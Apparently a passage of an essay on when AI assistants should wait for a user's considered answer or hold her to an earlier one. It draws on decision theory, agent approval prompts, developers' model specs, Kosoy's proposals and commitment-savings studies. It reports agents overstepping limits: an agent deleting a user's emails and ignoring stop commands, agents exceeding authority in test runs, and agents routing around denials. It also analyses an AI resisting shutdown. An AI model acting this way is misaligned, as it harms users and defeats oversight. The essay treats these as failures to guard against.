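If the assistant can already foresee on Friday how well she could recover from each choice, it can also include that in the trade-offs it shows her. A mistake with a loss of 1.5 after recovery warrants less hesitation than one with a loss of 3.

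### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. Development is permanent, but land left wild can still be developed later. They showed that being able to decide after learning more has a value of its own, which a planner should count against developing now. Claude Henry showed the same year that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often.

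An AI that waits for a considered answer is using the same idea, with the user's own reflection as the source of information. Suppose an irreversible action gains 100 if she would still want it after thinking it over and loses 100 if she wouldn't. She wants it now, and this answer has an 80% chance of surviving reflection. Acting immediately is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60

If the AI waits and acts only if she still agrees, it never suffers the loss. But there is a probability q that the opportunity disappears in the meantime, so waiting is worth

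0.8 × 100 × (1 − q) = 80(1 − q)

Waiting is better when q is below 25%. If s is the probability that her answer survives, G the gain and L the loss, the limit is

q < (1 − s)L / (sG)

The calculation assumes that her considered answer is always right. The last row of the table drops that assumption.

| Change to the example | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if the opportunity lasts | Wait if the chance of losing it is below |
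|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| Her answer is 95% likely to survive | 90 | 95 | 5% |
| A mistake costs 400 | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| The AI can recover enough that a mistake costs 40 | 72 | 80 | 10% |
| Her considered answer is right only 90% of the time | 60 | 70 | 14% |

A user who wavers has more to gain from waiting, provided she eventually stops wavering. If her considered answer were right only 80% of the time, waiting would gain nothing, because a "no" after reflection would leave the assistant with no reason to favor either of her two answers. The assistant therefore needs a reason to think she will answer better on Friday. It could help her do so by sending her the office hours, the household accounts and a list of the evenings she would have missed last month.

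Many opportunities have no deadline but become less likely each day, so the AI can't plan to ask at the last possible moment and has to choose when to ask. In the earlier toy model of reflection, the user's answer was right 69% of the time after one day, 84% after four and 93% after nine. Suppose she must choose between two permanent options, gaining 100 if she is right and losing 100 if she is wrong, and each day after the first there is a 5% chance that both options disappear. Her expected gain is 38 if she commits on day one, about 58 on day four and about 57 on day nine. The best time is day six, at about 60, though any day near it is almost as good.

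### A window that asks "are you sure?"

The simplest way to request a committed answer is a confirmation box. Boerstler and colleagues included one in the larger of their kidney studies. After a participant chose a patient, a window appeared with the words "You are about to give the kidney to Patient A" (or B), and the participant had to click "Yes, continue" or "No, go back". The researchers wanted to know how often people saw the choice they had just made as a mistake.

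Participants returned to the previous screen in under 2% of trials on every repeated pair, including the contested ones. On the contested pairs, they departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time. Even if every return had corrected one of these departures, the window would have caught only about a sixth of them. The true share is probably lower, since some people will have gone back after a misclick.

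People evidently gave many answers that they would not have given on another day, but they almost never wanted to take them back at the time. Some of these answers may not have been errors, so this doesn't show that the window missed most mistakes. But a second or two after a choice, the person is in the same mood and has the same considerations in mind, so the window can catch a slip of the finger but does little about poor judgement.

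It also appeared after each of about 60 choices in a session, gave participants no new information, and concerned hypothetical patients. Kosoy's request would be rare, follow a period of reflection, and include an explanation of the consequences. The result suggests that a box to click would be a poor substitute for her mechanism, but it isn't evidence that the mechanism itself would fail.

### Approval prompts in working agents

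AI agents that act on people's computers and accounts already ask for permission, but often too frequently or too late. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents completed the whole task before letting the user inspect the result. This works for a draft report, but not for a contract, which the user needs to check before the agent signs it.

Coding agents have tended towards the opposite extreme. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a prompt might ask permission to run a setup script with a routine name, although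 the script could contain any code.

These reports show that a person can formally approve an action without having decided anything about its consequences. They describe only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented damage.

An agent that learns from approvals could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people who keep approving requests may be tired or under pressure to deliver, and may not be expressing a preference. If a user quickly approves forty changes to her calendar out of impatience, the assistant could wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind losing her evenings.

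The makers of coding tools have responded by reducing the number of prompts. Anthropic introduced an automatic mode for Claude Code partly to relieve approval fatigue. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let users approve a single action or grant permission for a session or longer. Blanket permission suits small, reversible steps. For an irreversible step, it is nearly the opposite of Kosoy's mechanism, because the user agrees before anyone knows what she is agreeing to. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests sorting requests by how easily the user could recover from them, and adding stronger warnings or a further confirmation for those that are hard to undo.

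Sorting actions one at a time isn't always enough, because a series of harmless steps can add up to something permanent. The assistant might tell the employer that the user is interested, give up her place in an after-school club and recommend a colleague for her current post. She could approve each of these steps without ever having approved the move. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem with a screen that links the agent's earlier actions to the one it now proposes and shows their combined consequence. The screen contains the same facts as an ordinary log but arranges them by consequence instead of by time.

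A refusal has to cover the outcome as well as the particular action. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are built to look for another route when someone denies them permission. If the user won't let the assistant email her acceptance of a job offer, it shouldn't accept through the employer's website. Her committed answer should therefore be about taking the job, and the assistant should apply that answer to every way of accepting.

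### When the agent doesn't wait

All this assumes that the agent stops when it should. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It had followed this routine for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox it started deleting emails and ignored her messages telling it to stop. She had to run to her computer to halt it. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts the episode and says the agent appears to have lost her instruction when it compressed a large volume of mail to fit its working memory.

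The article also reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. The rate in ordinary use may differ. But if an agent can lose or override the instruction to wait, the request for a committed answer shouldn't depend on the agent remembering it. A developer could instead block the irreversible step in software until the user answers. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a roughly similar arrangement for the company's always-on agents, in which users write rules about what an agent may do alone and a separate check runs before it acts.

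### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, required an agent and its user to agree on a scope: which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop for approval. The agent could not step outside that scope even if doing so seemed to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also warned against asking users to confirm trivial actions, because they could get into the habit of confirming everything.

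When the user's values were unclear, OpenAI wanted the agent to minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. It recommended backups, trial runs and a record of how to reverse the agent's actions. In one of its examples, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to archive them instead, and to show a list of newsletters before it unsubscribes from any. Archiving removes much of the need for a committed answer, since the user can recover an email she turns out to want. An assistant following Kosoy's mechanism should look for reversible substitutes like this before it asks the user for anything.

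OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026 with one that starts from five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that a user can now explicitly switch off the rule about controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. He regrets this, though he adds that an AI model he consulted predicted little practical difference. A user who finds the pauses annoying can now remove a safeguard that was meant partly to protect her when she isn't paying attention.

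Like Kosoy's Dialogic RL, the new version of OpenAI's rule lets the AI help the user reflect, but the two differ on whether the AI may act on a prediction of the user's answer. Mowshowitz quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think, but it may not treat its forecast of the user's decision as a decision already made. In Dialogic RL, the AI may predict an answer instead of asking for it. If the assistant were 95% sure that by Friday the user would choose her evenings over the job, Dialogic RL could let it decline the job on Wednesday. Under OpenAI's rule, it would have to tell her what it expected and let her reply.

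OpenAI's rule seems better for a decision like this one. Not asking would save her at most a few minutes, which doesn't justify a one-in-twenty chance of turning down the wrong job. Prediction makes more sense when the user can't reply in time, or when there are so many small choices that asking about each one would tire her.

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives advice close to Kosoy's rule about timing. The company wants Claude to avoid delays where it can, for instance by asking a question and continuing with other work until someone replies. But it asks Claude to be especially cautious before destructive actions, because that is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worth the delay.

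The same document tells Claude to raise concerns before starting a task if possible, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through. This is a reason not to ask late. If the assistant has already had the employer draw up a contract and rearranged the children's week, a "no" on Friday disrupts several people's plans. An assistant could address this by asking for a committed answer before the first step that would be hard to undo, and by telling the user at the start which decisions it will bring back to her.

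### Whether the request is necessary

Kosoy's later version, a game between the user at different moments, doesn't use an explicit request. The AI compares 60 with 80(1 − q) as part of its ordinary planning, and it takes the 80% from the user's beliefs about her own future beliefs.

The later version handles one case better than the original mechanism does. Suppose the user knows that her employer will phone on Thursday evening and that she always gives in to him. The original mechanism would ask her at the last possible moment, just after the call. The later version would favour her Wednesday judgement, because on Wednesday she expects her Friday beliefs to be worse.

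Kosoy sees a related advantage over AI systems that forecast what a person will conclude after long thought. The forecast might describe a future in which somebody has manipulated that person, and the system would then act now on the manipulator's wishes. If the user is already aware of this danger, an AI that relies on her present beliefs will guard against it.

However, it is hard for the user, who has to know how likely her answer is to last, how much a few more days would improve it, and which influences would make it worse. She needn't put any of this into words, but the AI's choice between waiting and acting depends on her being roughly right.

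Suppose the user is 95% sure that her answer will survive reflection, but the true probability is 80%, and waiting carries a 10% chance of losing the opportunity. By her estimate, acting now is worth 90 and waiting is worth 85.5, so the AI acts, as the scheme requires. At the true probability, acting is worth 60 and waiting is worth 72, so her overconfidence leaves her 12 worse off in expectation.

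People may well be overconfident in this way, since the kidney participants hardly ever used the window to take back their answers, even though they often gave different ones in another session. An assistant that has watched a user for months may predict better than she can when she will change her mind, for instance from how long she hesitates.

Kosoy's criterion uses the user's beliefs rather than the assistant's better estimate. The assistant can still narrow the gap between them by showing her the record of her past decisions. If it tells her that she reversed four of her last twenty firm decisions within a week, she may lower her 95% estimate, which would give the assistant a reason to wait. She might also reply that those decisions were all about furniture and don't bear on this one.

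Another reason to keep asking openly is that an explicit request shows her what the AI thinks she wants while she can still correct it. If the AI plans around her beliefs without asking, it may have misunderstood them, and neither of them would find out until the contract was signed.

### If the AI has misunderstood the user

Kosoy's dangerousness bound limits the harm an AI can do when it can't model its user's beliefs accurately. She worries most about an AI that is powerful enough to do catastrophic damage but not capable enough to know that it shouldn't. The bound compares the AI with its baseline policy up to some event S, such as the arrival of a better assistant, and she wants the bound to hold for every S.

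If the assistant does nothing about the job before Friday, and the better assistant then keeps the user in her current post, she gets 8. If the assistant misreads her on Wednesday and accepts the job, and her current employer fills her post at once, the better assistant can get her only 6.5. The algorithm's dangerousness is the difference, 1.5. If the assistant had spent the week finding out about office hours instead, the result might have been 8.1 and the dangerousness −0.1.

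The comparison includes the event S to protect opportunities that the current AI would never have used. Suppose the assistant deletes an archive of the user's old work. If neither the assistant nor the baseline would ever have opened it, a comparison without S shows no harm, even though a better assistant might have used the archive to find her a new career.

Kosoy applies the test to a user who tries to switch the AI off. The AI could comply, resist without damaging anything, or do something irreversible to make the user give up. If complying is the baseline and the user's stated beliefs favour the shutdown, the irreversible response scores badly because the loss is permanent, and so does long resistance, because the loss accumulates. An AI with low dangerousness would resist briefly at most, and then comply.

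Kosoy also describes a variant of Dialogic RL in which the AI allows a small probability that all its assumptions are wrong and that it should shut down at once. The AI assumes that the user needs no annotation to understand the question of whether this is so. If it becomes sufficiently likely that the user would say yes at some future time when nobody has manipulated them, the AI shuts down without waiting to be asked. Acting on a predicted answer looks much safer here than it does with the job, because shutting down usually leaves more choices open. She concedes that the variant doesn't help if the user would say yes only after a catastrophe.

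She later proposed the Hippocratic principle, which is related to the dangerousness bound but stricter. Under this principle, an AI shouldn't leave things worse, by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. The formal version adds up the losses across the different ways the world might be, weighted by probability, and gains in one don't cancel losses in another. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely, and the assistant would leave the user 3 better off in one and 2 worse off in the other. The user gains 0.5 on average, but the expected loss is 1, and the principle requires that loss to be close to zero however long one waits before measuring.

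Kosoy doubted the dangerousness bound because, if the scheme needs debate, the AI can never rule out a further rebuttal that would change the user's answer. Testing doesn't remove this doubt. If the assistant tries 300 randomly chosen arguments on the user and none changes her mind, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such arguments would. But a worst-case guarantee also has to cover the remaining arguments, and one of them might have convinced her to turn the job down.

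## Deciding when an earlier answer should bind the user

In Kosoy's scheme, the user can still change her mind after giving the committed answer. A binding commitment is stronger because it holds her to the earlier choice even when she wants to drop it. An assistant should normally follow its user's current wishes, but people sometimes ask to be held to an earlier choice. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and keep him there when he tries to get free.

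### A task she will not want to do tomorrow

Suppose the user plans to ask her manager about working from home. Preparing for the conversation will take an unpleasant evening tomorrow, which costs her 6, and the conversation the day after will be worth 8. In the simplest model of present bias, she counts whatever happens now in full and multiplies everything later by a number β, which is less than 1. With β = 0.5, the plan is worth this much to her today:

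0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1

Tomorrow evening the effort is immediate and only the benefit is still to come, so the same plan is worth

−6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2

Today she wants to prepare tomorrow, but tomorrow she won't want to, even though she will have learned nothing new. She would give up to 1 today for an arrangement that made her prepare.

Now suppose one of her children falls ill, and preparing would cost her 10. Even by today's standards the plan is then worth 0.5 × (−10 + 8) = −1. If she were free she would skip it and get 0, so the arrangement harms her. If p is the chance that the cost rises to 10, binding herself is worth

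0.5 × (8 − 6(1 − p) − 10p) = 1 − 2p

This is positive only if p is below 50%. If the arrangement released her whenever a child was ill, it would be worth 1 − p, which is positive unless illness is certain. Choosing the right exceptions can therefore matter as much as binding her firmly, but somebody has to be able to check that the child is ill.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that someone who keeps reconsidering her plan will in general stick to it only if she discounts the future at a constant rate, so that the relative weight of two future dates stays the same as they approach. Present bias breaks this rule, because someone who weighs tomorrow and the day after equally today will favor tomorrow once it arrives.

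A naive user, like the planner who gave in at the donut shop, goes to bed sure that she will prepare, but then doesn't and gets nothing. A sophisticated user foresees the lapse and can use either of two strategies from Strotz. She can precommit, by removing the option not to prepare or attaching a penalty to it. Or she can plan consistently, by choosing the best plan among those she will actually carry out. For example, suppose a page of quick notes takes 1 unit of effort and returns 2.5 units of benefit. It is worth 0.75 to her today, less than the full preparation, but it is still worth 0.25 tomorrow evening, so she will write it.

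Kosoy's game, whose players are the user at different moments, is close to consistent planning because an equilibrium contains only moves that each player would choose when her turn comes. The game also allows precommitment, since today's player may want the AI to remove one of tomorrow's options today if it can.

Some philosophers think a rational person often needs neither strategy. A resolute chooser makes a sensible plan and carries it out because she made it, so she gets the plan's full benefit without paying anyone to enforce it. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen calls precommitment second best because it uses scarce resources and brings a person's choices only partly into line with her plans.

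The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a well-known difficulty for this view, Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it, and by the afternoon the money is either in your account or not. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier conclude that a person who did well to adopt the plan should drink the toxin. Many readers think it can't be rational to make yourself ill for nothing. Michael Bratman defends a milder view, that a person should normally stick to a plan as long as there is no problem with it, and should consider whether she will regret abandoning it.

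If the resolute view is right, an assistant could often help by reminding the user of her plan instead of enforcing it. But that depends on what kind of chooser she is. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* describes an experiment that used people's decisions and their valuations to tell the types apart. Most participants were naive or resolute, with naive slightly more common, and very few were sophisticated. This suggests that an assistant can't count on users to ask for binding when they need it, because naive users don't know they need it and resolute users can manage without it.

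### Savings accounts that lock

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer clients a binding savings account called SEED. Clients chose a date or a target sum and could not withdraw their money before reaching it. The bank made exceptions for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so it differed mainly in its restriction on withdrawals.

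The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups. The first group received a home visit offering them a SEED account, the second received a similar visit that encouraged them to save but didn't offer the account, and the third received no visit. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28.4%) accepted. Among women, those whose answers to hypothetical questions showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to accept, though this result was only borderline significant.

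After a year, savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients offered the lock than among those who received no visit, a difference of roughly 81% of what clients had held before. The average gain over clients who received only encouragement was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but clients offered the lock were 5.6 percentage points more likely than the encouraged group to have increased their savings at all, a statistically significant difference. The lock probably helped some people, but half the accounts never grew beyond the minimum opening deposit.

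The clients' behaviour once they could withdraw their money is more informative. Within the year, 110 accounts reached their chosen date, and clients left the money in 109 of them. Some of this may be inertia, but probably few of these clients had resented the lock.

Some clients may have wanted protection from other people as well as from themselves. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when the bank offered them the account. A user might want her assistant to hold her to an answer for the same reason, if she knows that her employer can persuade her to change it.

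Letting people set their own penalties can harm them. In *When Commitment Fails*, John argues that people with imperfect knowledge of their own preferences choose the wrong contract. John's experiment, also in the Philippines, offered low-income people a savings account with regular instalments and let each client set the penalty for missing them. The account greatly increased average savings, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set their penalties too low.

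In the preparation example, a penalty paid on the spot must be above 2 to make the user prepare. Suppose she knows she is present-biased but believes her β is 0.65. She expects the task to feel like −6 + 0.65 × 8 = −0.8 tomorrow, so she sets a penalty of 1. When the evening comes, the task feels like −2, so she skips it and pays the penalty, which leaves her worse off than if she had made no commitment.

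### Do people who choose commitment know themselves?

Economists have often treated demand for commitment as a sign of self-knowledge, reasoning that only someone who expects to lapse would pay to restrict herself. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. The conditional offer has no financial advantage, so it makes sense mainly as a way to motivate oneself.

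| Visits required in four weeks | Share choosing the condition | Estimated average loss to those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 64% | $7.91 |
| 12 or more | 49% | $18.69 |
| 16 or more | 32% | $10.51 |

The researchers also offered $80 on condition that people went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted these contracts, and about half of the people who committed to going more also committed to going less. Hardly anyone can need both contracts for self-control. Carrera and colleagues ruled out the possibility that participants had confused the two offers or stopped paying attention. They conclude that much of the demand came from errors in valuing the contracts, and perhaps from a tendency to accept any offer.

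Even random errors inflate the demand for something few people want. In an example from Carrera and colleagues, 5% of people really want an option and everyone chooses wrongly 10% of the time. The share who choose it is then

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%

and about two-thirds of those people don't want it.

Another result from the study strengthens the case against taking such requests at face value. Some participants saw their past attendance and learned that members tended to overestimate how often they would come. This made them more aware of their present bias, but *less* likely to choose the contracts for going more. When people can't be sure how hard it will be to go, someone who knows she tends to lapse will realize that she may miss the target and forfeit the $80.

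Participants randomly assigned a 12-visit contract did go more often, by 3.5 visits on average. But many people who chose a contract missed its target and lost the money, and others put off their visits until the end. Carrera and colleagues estimate that a simple payment for each visit would raise attendance by the same amount much more efficiently.

They also estimate that β was 0.55 on average, while participants believed it was 0.84. A user with those averages would expect tomorrow's preparation to be worth −6 + 0.84 × 8 = +0.72 when the time came, so she would see no need to bind herself. But with β at 0.55, it would be worth −1.6, and she would skip it. So an assistant can't rely on users to ask for binding when it would help them, and it can't assume that those who do ask would benefit.

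These results come from one gym and one type of contract, and Carrera and colleagues say other settings may differ. They cite Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan's study of data-entry workers, in which demand for commitment correlated with signs of present bias only after the workers had tried the contracts repeatedly. J-PAL (2021) reviewed twelve randomised evaluations of commitment savings and found no design that suited everyone. An assistant could apply both findings by starting with short, low-stakes commitments and checking how they turn out before accepting a serious one.

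### Psychiatric directives and the authority of a past self

Mental illness can change what a person wants so much that a binding request may protect her liberty overall. In an advance self-binding directive, someone with bipolar disorder writes down, while well, the signs that a manic episode is starting and the treatment she wants then, even if she refuses it. Dutch law provides for such directives. In a 2021 UK survey by Tania Gergel and colleagues, 82% of the 565 people with bipolar disorder who explained their views favoured these directives, mostly because they knew that their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

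These directives have some advantages over the job offer. The signs of an episode can be specific and visible to other people, such as three nights without sleep and a spending spree. The person has usually been through several episodes, so she knows what she is guarding against. She also normally recovers, so she can say afterwards whether she is glad the directive was followed, and rewrite it if she isn't.

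Dementia removes that last safeguard, and philosophers disagree about what should replace it. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems to enjoy every day. He imagines that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing life-prolonging treatment if she ever reached this state, and he argues that doctors should follow it. He reasons that Margo formed her views about what would make her whole life good when she could still think about it as a whole, and that her present contentment doesn't cancel them.

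Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that carers should look after Margo as she is now. A healthy person knows little about living with dementia and may misjudge how bad it is. People normally revise such opinions as they learn more, but Margo can no longer do so. Dresser had also drawn on Derek Parfit's work to ask whether an earlier self has any special authority over a later self who shares few of her memories or aims.

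Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees. His example of a young Russian nobleman resembles the case of an assistant deciding whether to hold a user to an earlier answer. The man expects to inherit a large estate and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade with age. He signs a document that will give the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit finds it understandable if she feels that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

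An assistant that accepted the wife's role would have to decide whether to serve the user's earlier or later self. Strotz, who met the same difficulty in economics, described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared the problem to brothers who take turns controlling a family estate. There is no neutral standpoint from which to decide whose preferences should win.

The user is psychologically almost the same on Friday as she was on Saturday, so she can't object that a different person bound her. But the short interval doesn't give Saturday's answer authority. Dworkin defends earlier wishes against later ones when a person has lost the capacity to judge her life as a whole, but he would let a competent person revoke a directive at any time. The user is competent on both days, so the case for binding her has to rest on her own request and the likelihood of a particular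 lapse.

### A record of what she has said

The theory of dialogue offers a much weaker way to hold people to what they say. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin gave each speaker in an argument a commitment store, a record of what she has asserted or conceded and not since withdrawn. Either party can ask the other to give a reason for an entry or to resolve a conflict between two entries. Hamblin insisted that the store records only what others may hold the speaker to in the conversation, which may differ from what she believes.

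In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed rules for withdrawing earlier statements. Nobody could build an argument on what another person had granted if speakers could retract anything without consequence, but speakers who could never retract would be wise to grant nothing. Walton and Krabbe therefore let the rules vary with the purpose of the conversation. In their more permissive kind of dialogue, a speaker can usually withdraw a statement, but she must also deal with any other commitments of hers that still imply it.

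Suppose the user's store contains two entries from Saturday: a free evening is worth £60 to her, and the new job would take up 184 of her free evenings a year. By those figures, the lost evenings are worth £11,040, more than the £8,000 pay rise. On Wednesday she says she wants the job. The assistant doesn't refuse, but it points out that she hasn't withdrawn either entry. She might now say that an evening is worth £40, which lowers the total to £7,360. She might also correct the number of evenings, or add something the sum left out, such as a better pension.

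To withdraw an earlier answer, the user has to write a sentence saying what she is giving up. This asks more of her than replacing the old answer with the new one, but it carries no penalty. The record would also help the assistant work out whether she had learned something or was just in a different mood. The assistant should keep a dated copy of withdrawn answers, since the pattern of withdrawals is also evidence, but it shouldn't argue from them as if they were still in force.

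A user who finds it tiring to explain herself may still leave an entry in the commitment store after she stops accepting it, and the assistant would mistake her fatigue for stable values. She should therefore be able to withdraw an answer without giving a reason. Since an entry in Hamblin's sense isn't a belief, the assistant also can't conclude from a consistent store that it has learned what she values.

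### Committing to a way of using an algorithm

A user can also bind herself to teach a system what she wants. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users of an algorithm designed to keep them engaged for as long as possible. A deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to open an item, but an impulsive part decides how long she stays, so time spent is a poor guide to what she values.

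Suppose an app can show the user career gossip, worth 4 to her, or ideas for evenings with her children, worth 5. She spends twice as long on the gossip once she opens it, so the app gains more from showing it. She can refuse to open gossip, but each time she loses the 4 she would have got from it. She benefits later if the app classifies her as a user who wants the ideas for evenings with her children.

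In the model, users move first by committing to a strategy, and the algorithm responds in the way that serves it best. Shirali calls it the burden of alignment that users must look far enough ahead for this to be worthwhile. If r(b) is the value of the item she really wants and r(a) the value of the tempting one, and other users' behaviour makes the algorithm favour the tempting item, she will refuse it only if her planning horizon is longer than

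r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here the threshold is 5 / (5 − 4) = 5 interactions. If the gossip were worth 4.5, the threshold would be 10, because she would give up more by refusing and gain less by winning. A user whose horizon is shorter than the threshold opens the gossip every time, so she ends up serving the algorithm's goal even though she is formally the leader.

Shirali then adds a button that costs the user a little effort, c, and gives her nothing directly. Pressing it tells the algorithm that she isn't interested, so she no longer has to show this only by refusing. If s is the time she spends on the wanted item divided by the time she spends on the tempting one, the threshold for small c becomes

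(r(b) − (s × r(a) − c)) / (r(b) − r(a))

With s = 0.5 and c = 0.1, it falls from 5 interactions to 3.1. The button works because it lets her send a message without giving up a reward, so she can press it and still open some of the gossip. Pressing it is informative because it has a downside that, in the model, people who really want gossip have no reason to accept.

This result is mathematical and was not tested on people. Shirali assumes that users know how much each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. A user who can't put a value on her evenings doesn't meet the first assumption. Still, the result suggests that a designer can sometimes replace a demanding commitment with a signal that takes little effort. An assistant might offer a button meaning "I'm doing this, but don't learn from it", so that a user's evening of work email didn't count as evidence that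 she likes working then.

### When a system could justifiably hold her to an answer

A system should refuse a user's current instruction because of an earlier one only if she asked it to. An answer such as "my evenings matter more" states a preference and doesn't authorise anyone to enforce it. The gym study is the best reason to doubt that a request is enough, since many participants requested contracts that worked against each other. To test a request, an assistant could ask the user again on another day and also offer to bind her in the opposite direction. It shouldn't bind her at all if she accepts both commitments.

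The user should also have described the lapse in advance, and what happens later should match her description. This only roughly distinguishes a lapse she predicted from a response to something new she has learned. A user who wrote "ignore me if I panic about money on rent day" may learn on rent day that her landlord is raising the rent. An assistant that goes by the date and her tone of voice couldn't tell whether she was panicking or had good reasons. It would have to hear her reasons, and even those might not settle the question, because people who are panicking can usually give reasons too.

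A notice period handles part of this better than a lock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a retirement plan that a saver can leave only with a month's notice. In the preparation example, suppose the user can cancel tomorrow's task only by saying so today. Judged today, the task is worth +1, so she keeps it. If she already knows that a child is ill and the cost will be 10, it is worth −1, and she cancels. The notice period blocks changes of mind caused by present bias and allows those caused by new information, and the assistant doesn't have to tell them apart. Strotz similarly proposed letting people bind their future spending as long as the binding didn't begin for a couple of years.

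A notice period fails when something urgent happens before it ends, such as a child falling ill, so it needs an emergency exit like the one in the SEED accounts. It also does little about influences that last longer than the notice. Someone exhausted for a month will still be exhausted when a week's notice runs out.

Before an earlier answer binds a user, there should be good reason to expect that she will be glad of the restraint afterwards, as people with bipolar disorder often expect to be. But the binding itself can cause her later approval, just as Bob came to approve of the conspiracy theories because he had seen them. A user held to her evenings for a year might come to love them because she had them. This objection is hard to answer when the change lasts, but it is weaker when the lapse is short and she returns to the state of mind she had before the restraint. Binding is therefore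 easier to defend for a night than for a year, and every commitment should have an end date.

Finally, the assistant shouldn't be the only one who can release her, and it should gain nothing by refusing. If it records, interprets and enforces the commitment, a mistake at any stage leaves her having to convince it of what she meant. She could name someone else who can release her at once, but that person may have a stake in the decision. A husband who would like the extra income, for example, is a poor choice. She would also have to tell that person things she may have told only the assistant. Even if she chooses well, an assistant that has learned to override its user when there is good reason may also do so when there isn't, so no commitment should limit her power to correct it or switch it off, even if she asks for one that does.

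The job offer as a whole doesn't meet these conditions. If the user changes her answer on Wednesday and prefers the money, she may have learned something since Saturday, and she never asked anyone to hold her to her earlier answer. The employer's phone call on Thursday evening does meet them. She knows from experience that she gives in to him, so on Wednesday she can tell the assistant not to send an acceptance before Friday morning, whatever she says on Thursday night. If he offers her something new, such as a trial period, she loses nothing by waiting, because she can still accept before the deadline.
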